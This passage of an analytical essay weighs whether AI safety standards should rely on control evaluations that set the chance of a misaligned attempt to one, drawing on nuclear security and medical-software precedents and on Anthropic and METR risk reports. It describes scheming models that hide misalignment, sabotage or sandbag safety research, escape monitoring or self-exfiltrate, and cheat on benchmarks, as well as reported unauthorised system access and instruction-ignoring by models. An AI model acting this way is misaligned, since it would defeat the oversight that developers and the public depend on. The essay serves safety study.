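METR normally counts cheating as failure, but considers none of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The lowest figure seems the wrong one to use for a control evaluation. A model that exploits a flaw in its test has not done the task as intended, but it has shown that it can find and use weaknesses in a system built to constrain it, an ability the red team has to match.

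Anthropic has had similar trouble. Its best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that this left the company less confident in its "low" risk rating.

Models still score well below the maximum on tests of covert ability. In the secret-task test, the success rate in runs with long written reasoning rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. When researchers asked the model to attempt only tasks it was confident of completing unnoticed, it attempted one and succeeded about 35 percent of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate in a second test, so Anthropic could not tell whether the 35 percent was a coincidence. If it was not a coincidence, letting the red team wait for its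 best opportunity already matters for models like Mythos Preview.

Low scores like these matter because Anthropic bases much of its wider safety argument on them, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains.

Harder tests would help, but they may not measure time horizons. Discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay about METR's benchmark, suggests that many new measures won't be in human hours. METR might be able to tell that a model makes people ten times as productive, but not whether its time horizon exceeds 200 hours. A standard's coverage limit of 200 hours would then be unenforceable.

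### A result with an expiry point

Here is how a coverage limit could work, with invented numbers. RobotCorp assembles a set of tasks that call on the same skills as an attack. Its current agent, Model A, has a time horizon of 4 hours on them, and its red team has one of 16 hours. The red team's attacks give a conditional risk of 2 percent. RobotCorp allows a factor of two for measurement error and better tools, so the result lapses at a measured ability of

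16 hours / 2 = 8 hours.

| Model | Measured ability | Highest plausible ability | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tested) | 4 hours | 8 hours | Yes |
| B (next release) | 6 hours | 12 hours | Yes |
| C (the one after) | 10 hours | 20 hours | No |

Model C scored below the red team, but it could be the stronger attacker if it had better tools or if measurement error made it look weaker than it is. The evaluation covers Model B only if RobotCorp keeps the same safeguards and uses the agent in the same way.

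If ability doubled every four months, the result would stay valid for about four months. But the factor of two may be too small, which would favor RobotCorp. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of METR's narrowest interval was about 3.5 times the estimate. With a factor of 3.5, the limit would fall to about 4.5 hours, and the result would stay valid for only about three weeks.

Evaluators already state the period that some of their conclusions cover. In November 2025, METR judged that further development beyond GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk for the threats it studied. That judgment was based on an aggressive six-month extrapolation and excluded sudden breaks in the trend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents inside four AI companies during one month. It concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without permission,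 but could not have made those groups hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second assessment that ran from August to October.

An expiry date alone would not account for a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic found a bigger difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview than between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to its experience with older models. A standard should therefore end a result's validity on its expiry date or once models exceed the ability limit, whichever comes first.

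The ability limit also has to use the right measure of ability. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) compares Mythos 5 with an internal Anthropic model known only as Model 2. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of ability, or about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8 percent against Mythos 5's 50.3 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A coverage limit based on the index might include Model 2 even if one based on the research test excluded it.

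*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, is stricter and allows no margin. It calls for a new certification after any change to the model, its prompt, its resources or the rules it works under, because only the testing procedure carries over to a new deployment. This is safer, but developers change prompts constantly, so many would be testing all the time. A margin seems reasonable for small updates, as long as a new model gets a new test.

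When a result lapses, the developer no longer has evidence that the conditional risk is below 100 percent, although the lapse itself doesn't raise the risk. In RobotCorp's case, the break-even propensity would drop from 0.5 percent to 0.01 percent. The company would have to run a new evaluation or produce fifty times stronger evidence that its agent won't attempt harm.

### Models far above human ability

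Balesni and colleagues doubt that any red team could be strong enough for a sufficiently capable model. *Safety Cases* raises the related concern that an AI system might think of strategies its testers never considered. Failed attempts by human testers, however many, are no evidence against an attack that depends on an idea no person has had.

Evaluators can make the test harder than real use by giving the red team knowledge and access that the model won't have, and by trying the safeguards in many situations that might arise later. The evaluation then covers models somewhat beyond human ability, but no one can say how far beyond. A red team that knows every detail of the safeguards may still miss a flaw that a much more capable model would see at once.

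The better answer is to have a model far above human ability play the red team itself, so that human ability no longer limits the coverage. The dispute is about whether developers can make such a model try. They would have to train it by reward, because people cannot write examples better than its own best work, and even then the model might never reveal its best strategy. Developers also have to recognise success. RobotCorp can use a simulation to check whether a faulty arm hits a dummy, but it may be unable to tell that a brilliant piece of safety research contains a deliberate error.

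Even if the model does try and the evaluators can score it, it may defeat every safeguard they have. A measured conditional risk of 60 percent would be valid and give RobotCorp good reason not to use the agent, but it wouldn't help the company argue that the agent is safe. A low result would be more welcome but harder to trust, because strong safeguards and a model that lost on purpose would produce the same score.

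## Nuclear security and medical software as precedents

Nuclear regulators have to judge a plant's defences without knowing how likely an attack is. The committee behind the main standard for medical software could not agree on how to work out the probability that a program fails. People in both fields set the unknown probability to one, and have argued ever since about which decisions that value is suitable for.

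### Conditional risk in nuclear security

Security engineers usually write the risk from an attack as

Risk = P(attack) × (1 − system effectiveness) × consequence.

Biringer and Danneels's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures* defines system effectiveness as the probability that the security system defeats the attack, so one minus that figure is the probability that the attack succeeds. This makes its risk equation equivalent to the one for AI. P(attack) corresponds to propensity, and a control evaluation measures the probability that an attack succeeds.

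Analysts often set P(attack) to one and call the result conditional risk, meaning the expected loss if somebody attacks. They do this partly because serious attacks on nuclear sites are too rare for a reliable estimate of their probability, and partly because defenders can directly control the security system but not anybody's decision to attack.

Analysts estimate how effective a site's security is by tracing a route that intruders might take through it. *Methodology and Application of Physical Security Effectiveness Based on Dynamic Force-on-Force Modeling* (Christian, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which multiplies the chance that guards intercept the intruders by the chance that the guards then win. Only sensors that go off early enough for the guards to arrive in time count towards the chance of interception.

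Suppose a route has three such sensors, which detect intruders 50, 80 and 90 percent of the time. The chance that at least one goes off is

1 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 99 percent.

If the guards win 90 percent of the fights, the system is 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1 percent effective, and an attack succeeds 10.9 percent of the time. If a successful attack causes a loss of $1 billion, the conditional risk is $109 million. The expected annual loss is $109,000 if the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and $1,090 if it is 1 in 100,000.

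Conditional risk is enough to choose between improvements to this route. Training that raised the guards' chance of winning to 95 percent would cut the conditional risk by $49.5 million. A better first sensor that detected 75 percent of intruders would cut it by $4.5 million. Training is therefore 11 times as valuable as the sensor whatever P(attack) is, provided neither improvement changes P(attack).

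But conditional risk is not enough to decide whether the training is worth its price. If the training costs $1 million a year, it is worth buying only when the chance of an attack is above about 2 percent a year. An analyst who left P(attack) at one would approve it even at $49 million a year.

When a site has several routes, Biringer and Danneels rate the whole system by the weakest one. A plant that stops intruders 95, 90 and 60 percent of the time on its three routes is therefore rated 60 percent effective, although the average is 82 percent. The same logic applies to a control evaluation in which the red team chooses its own strategy.

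### The adversary a plant must defeat

No plant could defeat every conceivable attacker, so an effectiveness figure means little unless the attackers are specified. The design basis threat describes them, often in only a few paragraphs, giving their number, methods, tools and weapons, and the acts they are willing to commit. In Biringer and Danneels's method, analysts write it using police and intelligence information, past incidents and facts about the site's staff.

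For nuclear sites, a government authority defines the threat, according to *Physical Protection 101* (2008), a Sandia National Laboratories training course. The plant's owner therefore can't choose to plan for only a weak attacker. AI developers mostly decide for themselves who is on the red team and what help it gets.

American regulations require a nuclear power plant's protection programme to prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. Christian and colleagues list some of the detailed requirements. The operator must keep at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times, test intrusion alarms at least every seven days, and demonstrate that its armed staff are effective. All these requirements apply regardless of how unlikely an attack is. An operator may propose different measures that meet the same objective, but few have done so, perhaps because such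 proposals are hard to analyse with existing tools.

Operators can test the guards with force-on-force exercises, in which one team plays the attackers and the guards try to stop them. Sandia National Laboratories estimates the guards' chance of winning as the fraction of engagements they win when every engagement starts from the same conditions. A plant that stages only a few exercises learns little from this fraction. If the guards win three out of three, the plant can be 95 percent confident only that they would win at least 37 percent of the time. Winning twenty out of twenty would raise that to 86 percent. Analysts can also estimate the guards' chance of winning using expert opinion, tabletop exercises and computer simulation.

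An AI developer can run hundreds of red-team trials without the work stoppages that such trials cause at a nuclear plant, so its estimate of how often a given red team succeeds can be much more precise than a nuclear operator's.

Christian and colleagues give simulated results for a hypothetical plant. In 1 percent of the simulations, the attackers disabled all the equipment they targeted, which the conventional method would count as a defeat for the defenders. But damage to the reactor core takes longer, so operators have time to bring in portable backup equipment. When the researchers accounted for this, the probability of core damage given an attack fell from 1.3 to 0.09 percent. They used plausible inputs rather than data from a real plant, so the fourteenfold reduction is only an illustration.

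Defining the opponent also divides responsibility for defense. American licensing rules do not require a nuclear plant to defend itself against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, so the U.S. government has to deal with attackers that strong. No one has taken on the equivalent duty for AI models more capable than the red team, and a developer could not easily hand it to someone else because the model runs inside the developer's own systems.

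### Sabotage and the PRA standard

The ASME/ANS standard excludes sabotage and terrorism, so nuclear engineers who follow it add up the risk from events such as earthquakes and burst pipes and leave out deliberate attacks. They do not set P(attack) to one and include the result in the total. A separate set of rules requires the plant to be able to defeat a defined attacker.

This weakens the precedent for an AI standard. Nuclear regulators accept a judgement about safeguards that doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, but they don't add it to the risk from accidents. If a plant's accident sequences added up to a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage a year, an entry of 1.3 percent for attacks would be 1,300 times as large as everything else in the assessment. Such an entry would also conflict with regulators' preference for realistic estimates.

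### The dispute over attack probability

Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor and a founder of nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), doubted as early as 1976 that the method could cover deliberate acts. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, quotes his view that the probability of an attack lacks statistical properties that PRA relies on, such as randomness.

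Wyss, a risk analyst at Sandia, has developed the objection. In a safety calculation, the frequency of the initiating event doesn't depend on the other terms. A pump doesn't become more likely to fail when its failure would be disastrous. In a security calculation, every term depends on the others, because an attack happens only if somebody wants the outcome, finds a weakness, obtains the means, accepts the costs and the risk of failure, and prefers this target to every other one they know of.

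Suppose a group will attack a plant only if its chance of success is at least 15 percent. One plant improves its defences, and the group's chance there falls from 20 to 10 percent. The group gives up on that plant, so the risk to the plant from this group falls to zero, but the group may attack another plant instead. An analyst who keeps P(attack) fixed would miss both effects and conclude that the risk has halved. Wyss calls these effects deterrence and threat shifting, and considers a security risk method essentially useless if it ignores them.

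P(attack) can also change overnight, when a new group forms or a new weapon becomes available. If analysts give a single best guess, managers may act on a figure that is badly wrong. If analysts include all the uncertainty, it obscures the differences between the options. Wyss accepts that Bayesian methods can always produce a number, which might help with broad comparisons, such as between safety and security risks. An estimate based on current intelligence is also useful for deciding which sites need extra protection immediately. The objection is to using P(attack) for long-term decisions.

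Budgets give people a reason to lower the same term, frequency of attack. Christian and colleagues report that security forces make up nearly 20 percent of the workforce at American nuclear plants. At the US Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, people looking for savings often proposed lowering the frequency of attack in the "Conditional risk Equation", arguing that attacks hardly ever happen. *Frequency of attack and the safeguards and security risk evaluation process*, a conference paper on these proposals, argues that attacks are rare because the defences deter them, and that attackers are still interested in nuclear sites.

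If the reply is right, using a low attack frequency to justify security cuts could be a serious mistake. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and 10 percent of attacks succeed, so the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. The owner then dismisses half the guards, which raises the success rate to 50 percent. Calculated with the old attack frequency, the risk appears to have risen fivefold. But if the cuts also raise the chance of an attack to 5 percent a year, the true risk is 2.5 percent, or 250 times what it was.

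The paper assumes, without proof, that the defences deter attacks. A long record without attacks could also mean that nobody wanted to attack. The owner cannot tell from the record alone which explanation is right, so the record is a poor reason to weaken the defences.

The same goes for AI agents. If RobotCorp monitors all of its agent's work for a year and the agent attempts nothing harmful, RobotCorp has some evidence about how the agent behaves under full monitoring. It can't use that record to justify switching the monitoring off, since a scheming agent might have been waiting for exactly that. Any propensity credit should therefore apply only while the developer keeps the safeguards it had when it collected the evidence.

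The conference paper also proposes letting sites use a lower frequency if they show which parts of their protection discourage attackers. It assesses this with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a technique for breaking a complicated judgement into smaller ones, and uses insiders as its examples.

### Ranking attacks by difficulty

In *Risk-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Wyss (2011) prefers to leave the probability of attack out of long-term planning and ask how difficult each attack would be. Defenders can't observe an attacker's intentions, but they can study what an attack on their own site would require. Wyss grades attacks on 13 features, including the number of people, their training, help from insiders, ingenuity and stealth. Each feature gets a level from 1 to 5. Level 1 is worth one point and each higher level is worth three times the one below, so totals range from 13 to 1,053.

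| Attack | Difficulty score |
|---|---|
| The Oklahoma City bombing | 21 |
| Theft of personal data from a reasonably well-defended organisation | 43 |
| Sabotage at a temporary high-security site | 157 |

Counting each level three times as much as the one below is a choice that affects the results. If each level counted only twice as much, the scores would be 17, 26 and 59. The order would stay the same, but the hardest attack would score 3.5 times as high as the easiest instead of 7.5 times. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the ratios, and neither can be used as a probability.

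Managers then compare each attack's difficulty with its consequences and first address those that are both easy and severe. Blocking a difficult attack may achieve little if an easier one with worse consequences remains. Wyss argues that difficulty is a better basis for planning because it changes more slowly and predictably than the likelihood of an attack.

A developer applying this method to AI would ask how capable a model must be to defeat the safeguards. This question is close to that of capability coverage, and the developer could answer it without estimating propensity. But RobotCorp can't tell from a difficulty score of 157 whether it meets its limit of 1 in 10,000, and it can't use the score alongside accident probabilities in a PRA.

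### Outsiders, insiders and improving attackers

Difficulty changes slowly at a nuclear plant partly because the attackers are people. A small armed group's capabilities stay roughly the same from year to year, so a mock attack remains informative for some time. In the earlier example of an AI model whose ability doubled every four months, RobotCorp's control evaluation lapsed after about four months, so a design basis threat for AI would need revising several times a year.

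Mock attackers are also the same kind of attacker as those they represent, which isn't true of security engineers who play an AI agent.

A coding agent is more like what Sandia National Laboratories calls an insider, a person with authorised access, than like the outsiders guards mostly train to keep out. Nuclear sites deal with insiders partly by checking whether staff are trustworthy. Sandia's course treats these checks as a separate system that has to work alongside physical protection such as guards and fences.

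Nuclear plants try to avoid employing people who are likely to attack, even though nuclear security's equation sets P(attack) to one. They therefore assess propensity informally but leave it out of the calculation. The equivalent for an AI model would be evidence about its training and conduct, which a developer need not collect if a standard accepts a control evaluation on its own. The developer also has far more influence over its model than a plant has over terrorists, because it trains the model.

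### The 100 percent rule for medical software

The worst-case assumption has a precedent in IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. If a hazard could arise from software not behaving as specified, the 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume that the probability of such a malfunction was 100 percent.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, quotes the standard's reason, which was that there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software failures with traditional statistical methods. A committee writing a standard for AI risk models could give almost the same reason about propensity.

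The rule helped manufacturers assign their software to one of three safety classes. Roughly, a failure of class A software cannot injure anyone, a class B failure can cause a non-serious injury, and a class C failure can kill or seriously injure someone. The class determines how much work the manufacturer must do. For example, the Johner Institute explains that class B requires a documented software architecture and class C also requires a detailed design. Without the rule, a ventilator manufacturer could claim that its software almost never fails and do the minimum, even though a failure could kill a patient.

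A manufacturer can move its software to a lower class by adding protection outside it, such as a mechanical part that stops a motor from crushing a finger, or a second program that runs on separate hardware and checks the first. A monitoring component inside the same software system doesn't count. A comparable rule for AI agents would give no credit for an agent's checks on itself.

Many people took the rule to mean that the probability of harm is 100 percent. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* corrects this by splitting the probability of harm in two:

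P(harm) = P1 × P2,

where P1 is the probability of a hazardous situation and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. Imagine a program that recommends one of five drugs, and suppose 1 percent of patients are allergic to drug A. If a failed program always recommends drug A, P1 is 100 percent and the probability of harm is 1 percent. If it picks a drug at random, P1 is 20 percent and the probability of harm is 0.2 percent. Even with failure certain, the analyst has to decide what kind of failure to assume, just as a red team has to settle on a particular kind of attempt.

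### Criticism of the rule

The Johner Institute mainly criticizes the rule's effect on software sold without a device. If the program is assumed certain to display the wrong medication, an injury can be prevented only if the user notices the error or the patient tolerates the drug. The resulting risk is rarely acceptable, so a manufacturer of such software that followed the rule in its risk analysis could sell almost none of it. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, replies that the 100 percent assumption was only for assigning safety classes, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

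The institute also argues that a single passed test refutes the 100 percent figure. This argument is weak because the figure was a worst-case value, not a prediction. Likewise, seeing a model behave well once would not refute the assumption that its propensity is one.

A better argument is that manufacturers also find it hard to estimate how often users will make mistakes, yet nobody tells them to assume that users always will. Manufacturers also don't need precise estimates, because each band in a typical table of acceptable risks spans about a factor of 100. The Johner Institute thinks that newly written software should fail in at most 1 in 100 uses if its makers follow good practice and test nearly all the code, and that proven software should fail in at most 1 in 1,000. For the program that always recommends drug A when it fails, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would lower the probability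 of harm from 1 percent to 0.01 percent.

Those failure rates are rules of thumb, but they are based on decades of experience with software failures that users could see. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models that have hidden goals.

### What the 2015 amendment changed

Accounts of the 2015 amendment conflict. The Johner Institute says at the start of its article that the amendment deleted the 100 percent requirement, but later quotes the amended standard: "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1."

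The amendment's text resolves the conflict. IEC (2015) replaced the paragraphs on safety classification. Under the new version, manufacturers must assign a class according to the risk of harm from a hazardous situation to which the software can contribute in a "worst-case-scenario", after accounting for protection outside the software. The line that the Johner Institute quotes applies to "determining the software safety classification". The amendment therefore removed the old sentence and kept the assumption for classification only. Manufacturers may use a lower probability when they estimate the actual risk.

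The new wording also has a problem. Software belongs in class B or C only if the risk is still unacceptable after the manufacturer has counted the outside protection, but manufacturers generally can't sell products with unacceptable risks, as the Johner Institute points out.

The assumption has also spread beyond its intended use. Some auditors still insist on the 100 percent figure from the 2006 edition. Manchikanti, writing in *Software Risk Management & probability of occurrence as per IEC 62304* on a forum for quality professionals, concluded after several readings of the standards that an initial risk estimate should give every software hazard the highest probability level. If careful readers can mistake a classification rule for a rule about risk estimates, an AI standard that sets propensity to one would have to specify which calculations use that value.

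### The planned second edition

The IEC is now working on a second edition. Kaestner, who has helped write the standard since 2013, outlined the plans in a webinar with Furlong, *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*. Two levels of rigour will replace the three classes, with the lower roughly matching class A and the higher covering classes B and C. A manufacturer will qualify for the lower level if its software is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible.

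The draft distinguishes a defect, which is a mistake in the program, from a failure, which is what happens when the mistake takes effect. Manufacturers will have to assume that their software contains defects, but may claim a lower probability of failure if they can justify it. If they can't quantify that probability, they should use the highest level.

| Version | What manufacturers assume | Where the assumption applies |
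|---|---|---|
| 2006 edition | Failure is certain | Meant for classification, but often read more widely |
| 2015 amendment | Failure is certain | Classification only |
| Draft second edition | Defects are certain, and failures may be less likely if justified | Choosing the level of rigour |

The committee has moved from a fixed value towards a default that manufacturers can override with evidence, but it still has to decide what evidence is good enough. Kaestner and Furlong report that much of its current work is on an annex about the meaning of "worst case", "unlikely" and "negligible harm", and that it received about 1,500 comments on its draft. The edition will also include requirements for planning the use of AI in medical software.

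The Johner Institute expects the committee to issue a second draft next, with no final draft before 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. The IEC forecasts publication in October 2028. By then, the committee will have been working with the 100 percent assumption, in one form or another, for more than twenty years.

### Why bugs are easier than schemers

A worst-case assumption is much simpler to use for software bugs, because a bug does not plan. If a program fails in 1 percent of real uses, it will also fail in about 1 percent of tests drawn at random from those uses, because it won't detect that it is being tested and behave better.

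A scheming model could also target its errors, which a bug doesn't do. In the drug program example, suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are allergic to drug A. A program stuck on drug A would recommend it to everyone and harm those 100, but doctors would probably notice within hours that every patient was getting the same prescription. A scheming model with access to the medical records could recommend drug A only to the 100 allergic patients. It would harm just as many people with a hundredth of the suspicious prescriptions, each of which would look like an isolated mistake.

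Outside safeguards also work differently against software bugs and scheming models. A doctor who catches 90 percent of a program's random errors may catch far fewer of the errors that a model has picked because doctors tend to miss them. An engineer can assume that buggy software will fail, then estimate the chance of harm from experience with how devices and users behave. That experience may be misleading if a model is scheming, so the engineer needs a red team to find out which errors get through.

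## What a standard loses by ignoring propensity

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports assess both how likely its models are to attempt serious harm and how likely an attempt is to succeed. A standard that ignored propensity would, roughly, drop the first assessment. A reader can see what would be lost by checking how much of the conclusion the second assessment supports on its own.

### Anthropic's ratings for Claude Mythos Preview

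By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and research. Anthropic considered whether the model might tamper with this work in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely, excluding honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. The company assessed the model's alignment separately from its own monitoring and security.

Anthropic started from a fairly strong expectation that its training does not produce models with coherent misaligned goals. Staff screened the training tasks for any that might reward power-seeking, monitored the training, and studied how the model behaved in tests and early internal use. They found no sign of a hidden goal, which left three explanations:

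- The model has no dangerous tendencies beyond the faults already found.
- It has such tendencies and hid them.
- It has such tendencies, but nothing in the assessment brought them out.

Anthropic doubted that the model had hidden anything, because the model seemed too bad at keeping secrets. It also doubted that the assessment had missed much, because early internal use probably included real opportunities for every kind of harm under consideration. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of them.

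The model was known to sometimes ignore instructions to get past a technical obstacle, and in fewer than 2 in a million responses it was also dishonest about this or made its actions harder to notice.

Anthropic then examined six ways in which the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and rated how much reassurance each protective factor gave:

| Pathway | Low propensity | Monitoring | Other protection |
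|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Moderate | Weak | Moderate: people check important results |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Weak: people check important results |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate: ordinary computer security |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak | Weak: future defences should be better |
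| Copying itself to outside computers | Moderate | Weak | Moderate: limited harm if it succeeded; weak: security around the model's files |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Weak | Weak | Weak: staff may notice unusual computer use |

For the last pathway, Anthropic also drew moderate reassurance from the model's apparent lack of any wish to use an unmonitored copy for harm.

The overall rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but its greater capability outweighed the improvement. The company expected to need faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. It first wrote that it had an achievable path to this, but in a revised version it claimed such a path only for the alignment failures it had already identified.

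### The ratings without propensity

Without the propensity column, monitoring gives weak reassurance for four pathways and moderate reassurance for two. Only the pathway of planting weaknesses in code keeps two moderate factors. The pathways involving corrupted training data and unmonitored copies have no factor rated above weak. Anthropic did not publish an overall rating that assumes the model attempts harm, but these ratings seem too weak to support "very low".

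Suppose, using invented values, that a moderate factor cuts the risk tenfold, a weak one halves it, and all the factors are independent. Dropping propensity would then raise the estimated risk tenfold for four of the pathways. The increase would be twentyfold for unmonitored copies, where Anthropic counts both a weak and a moderate factor, and for deliberately bad research, where Anthropic adds a weak factor because training on similar tasks discourages the model from holding back.

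A weak rating for monitoring is not the same as a high success rate in a control evaluation. Anthropic had not tested some of its blocking measures against these six pathways, so the weak rating partly reflects missing evidence. A standard that gave no credit for low propensity would have the real benefit of giving Anthropic a strong reason to run those tests.

A standard that ignores propensity still makes some assumptions about the model's behaviour. Anthropic argues that catching even a small share of attempts to sabotage selected research would probably be enough, because staff would then search for similar ones. This works against a model that tries often. If monitoring catches 5 percent of attempts, a model that makes 50 has a 92 percent chance of getting caught at least once, compared with 5 percent for a model that makes only one.

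Ignoring propensity also makes it hard to plan for deliberately bad research. Anthropic expected that a model holding back on a high-priority project would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to get an experiment or safeguard right. If the company assumed that the model would always hold back, it would have to plan as though a three-month safety project could take a year. That may be sensible for one crucial safeguard, but it would be an unreasonable way to schedule a whole research department's work.

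### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers two more capable models, Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. It also divides misalignment more finely, into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (appearing across a broad range of situations), and unknown misalignment that depends on an unusual context. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the report treats the risk from each kind as the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

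| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about occurrence or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Setting the probability that misalignment exists to one changes the risk estimate little for known misalignment, because people have already observed it. It changes the estimate greatly for hidden, pervasive misalignment. Suppose such misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist, meaning 2 percent, and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm, meaning 60 percent. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8 percent. If the misalignment certainly exists, the chance is 40 percent.

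Anthropic bases its verdict of "very unlikely" on four weaker judgments. It considers hidden, pervasive misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given its attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, somewhat unlikely given how it trained these models, and unlikely given its alignment assessment. Combining these judgments is reasonable if each adds separate evidence. If the probability were 20 percent based on the first and each of the others halved the odds, the result would be about 3 percent. But if a model could hide its misalignment from all the later checks, the probability would stay at 20 percent.

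Much therefore depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to reason, plan or act against oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Those include claims about both occurrence and mitigation, so one mistake could make both terms too low.

The order of the argument had changed since February. The first two claims about sabotage in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) concerned prior expectations and the alignment assessment, which are both evidence about propensity. By August, the argument about propensity explicitly relied on a claim about ability.

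Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" because of that summer's cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A standard that fixes propensity at one would have missed most of what those incidents showed about how the models behave.

A standard that ignores propensity should still have taken into account what the incidents showed about detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan missed one of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. That case dated from January, and staff identified it only after an August search turned up more transcripts. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Slow detection would worsen both the conditional risk and the estimate of propensity.

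### What reviewers made of it

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, because they had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

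METR took a similar position on a separate part of the August report, about the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier review of the February report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

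A reviewer can accept a rating while doubting the argument behind it. That is awkward for a standard built on peer review, since in the nuclear version reviewers are expected to check the analysis as well as the answer. It is also hard to avoid because, as thezvi points out, nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium".

He would lean towards "medium" himself. He agrees that hidden, pervasive misalignment is probably absent, but rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain it. If such misalignment existed, everyone would have failed to detect it, and he doubts that people can mitigate a problem they don't know they have. This criticism matters a great deal for a worst-case standard, which would assume the misalignment exists and rely only on the claim about safeguards, the part of the argument he trusts least.

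I think he overstates it slightly.

A safeguard can block a forbidden action even if nobody knows that the model is misaligned, but monitoring that relies on detecting suspicious behaviour does not have this advantage.

He also objects to the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, because the context could simply be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. And he rejects the claim that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient. The August list adds two pathways to the six from April: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. He argues that good answers to eight threats a company has thought about are weak evidence about a threat it hasn't considered. Control evaluations have the same limitation, since their red teams also work towards a harm chosen in advance.

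### When the worst-case rule picks the wrong model

Suppose RobotCorp must choose between two coding agents, and a standard tells it to prefer the one with the lower conditional risk:

| | Propensity | Conditional risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Model B | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

The rule favours Model B, although its estimated risk is 50 times higher than Model A's. A standard that set propensity to one and allowed a risk of up to 7 percent would approve B and reject A.

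RobotCorp can see the mistake without precise propensities. Attempts by A succeed twice as often as attempts by B, so B is safer only if it is less than twice as likely as A to make an attempt. B is an estimated 100 times as likely. Even if A's true propensity were seven times its estimate and B's were a seventh of its estimate, A would still be safer. An error that scaled both propensities by the same factor would not affect the comparison.

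The best defence of the rule is that A's good record may be misleading. A's higher conditional risk suggests that it is the more capable model, which may make it better at recognising tests. If A is concealing a true propensity of 10 percent, its risk is 1 percent, twice B's.

How likely would concealment have to be before RobotCorp should choose B? Let q be the probability that A is concealing a propensity of 10 percent. The two models are equally risky when

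q × 1% + (1 − q) × 0.01% = 0.5%,

which gives a q of about 49 percent. But a concealed schemer might be certain to attack at some point during the deployment. A's risk would then be 10 percent if it were concealing, and the models would be equally risky at a q of only about 5 percent. That is close to the 4.3 percent that remained of a 10 percent prior after a clean test with a 60 percent detection rate. The choice between A and B could therefore be a close one, but RobotCorp can see this only by considering propensity.

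### Why nuclear regulators ask for realism

In a 1995 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked that the probabilistic risk assessments behind its decisions be as realistic as practicable. It also wanted to use them to reduce unnecessary conservatism in its rules. More realism doesn't have to mean less caution, because a pessimistic figure in one part of a risk model can hide a danger in another.

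Imagine a nuclear plant whose analysts estimate most causes of core damage realistically but use a worst-case figure for fire:

| Cause | Realistic estimate, per million years | Estimate with worst-case fire |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 8 | 8 |
| Earthquake | 2 | 2 |
| Fire | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 11 | 60 |

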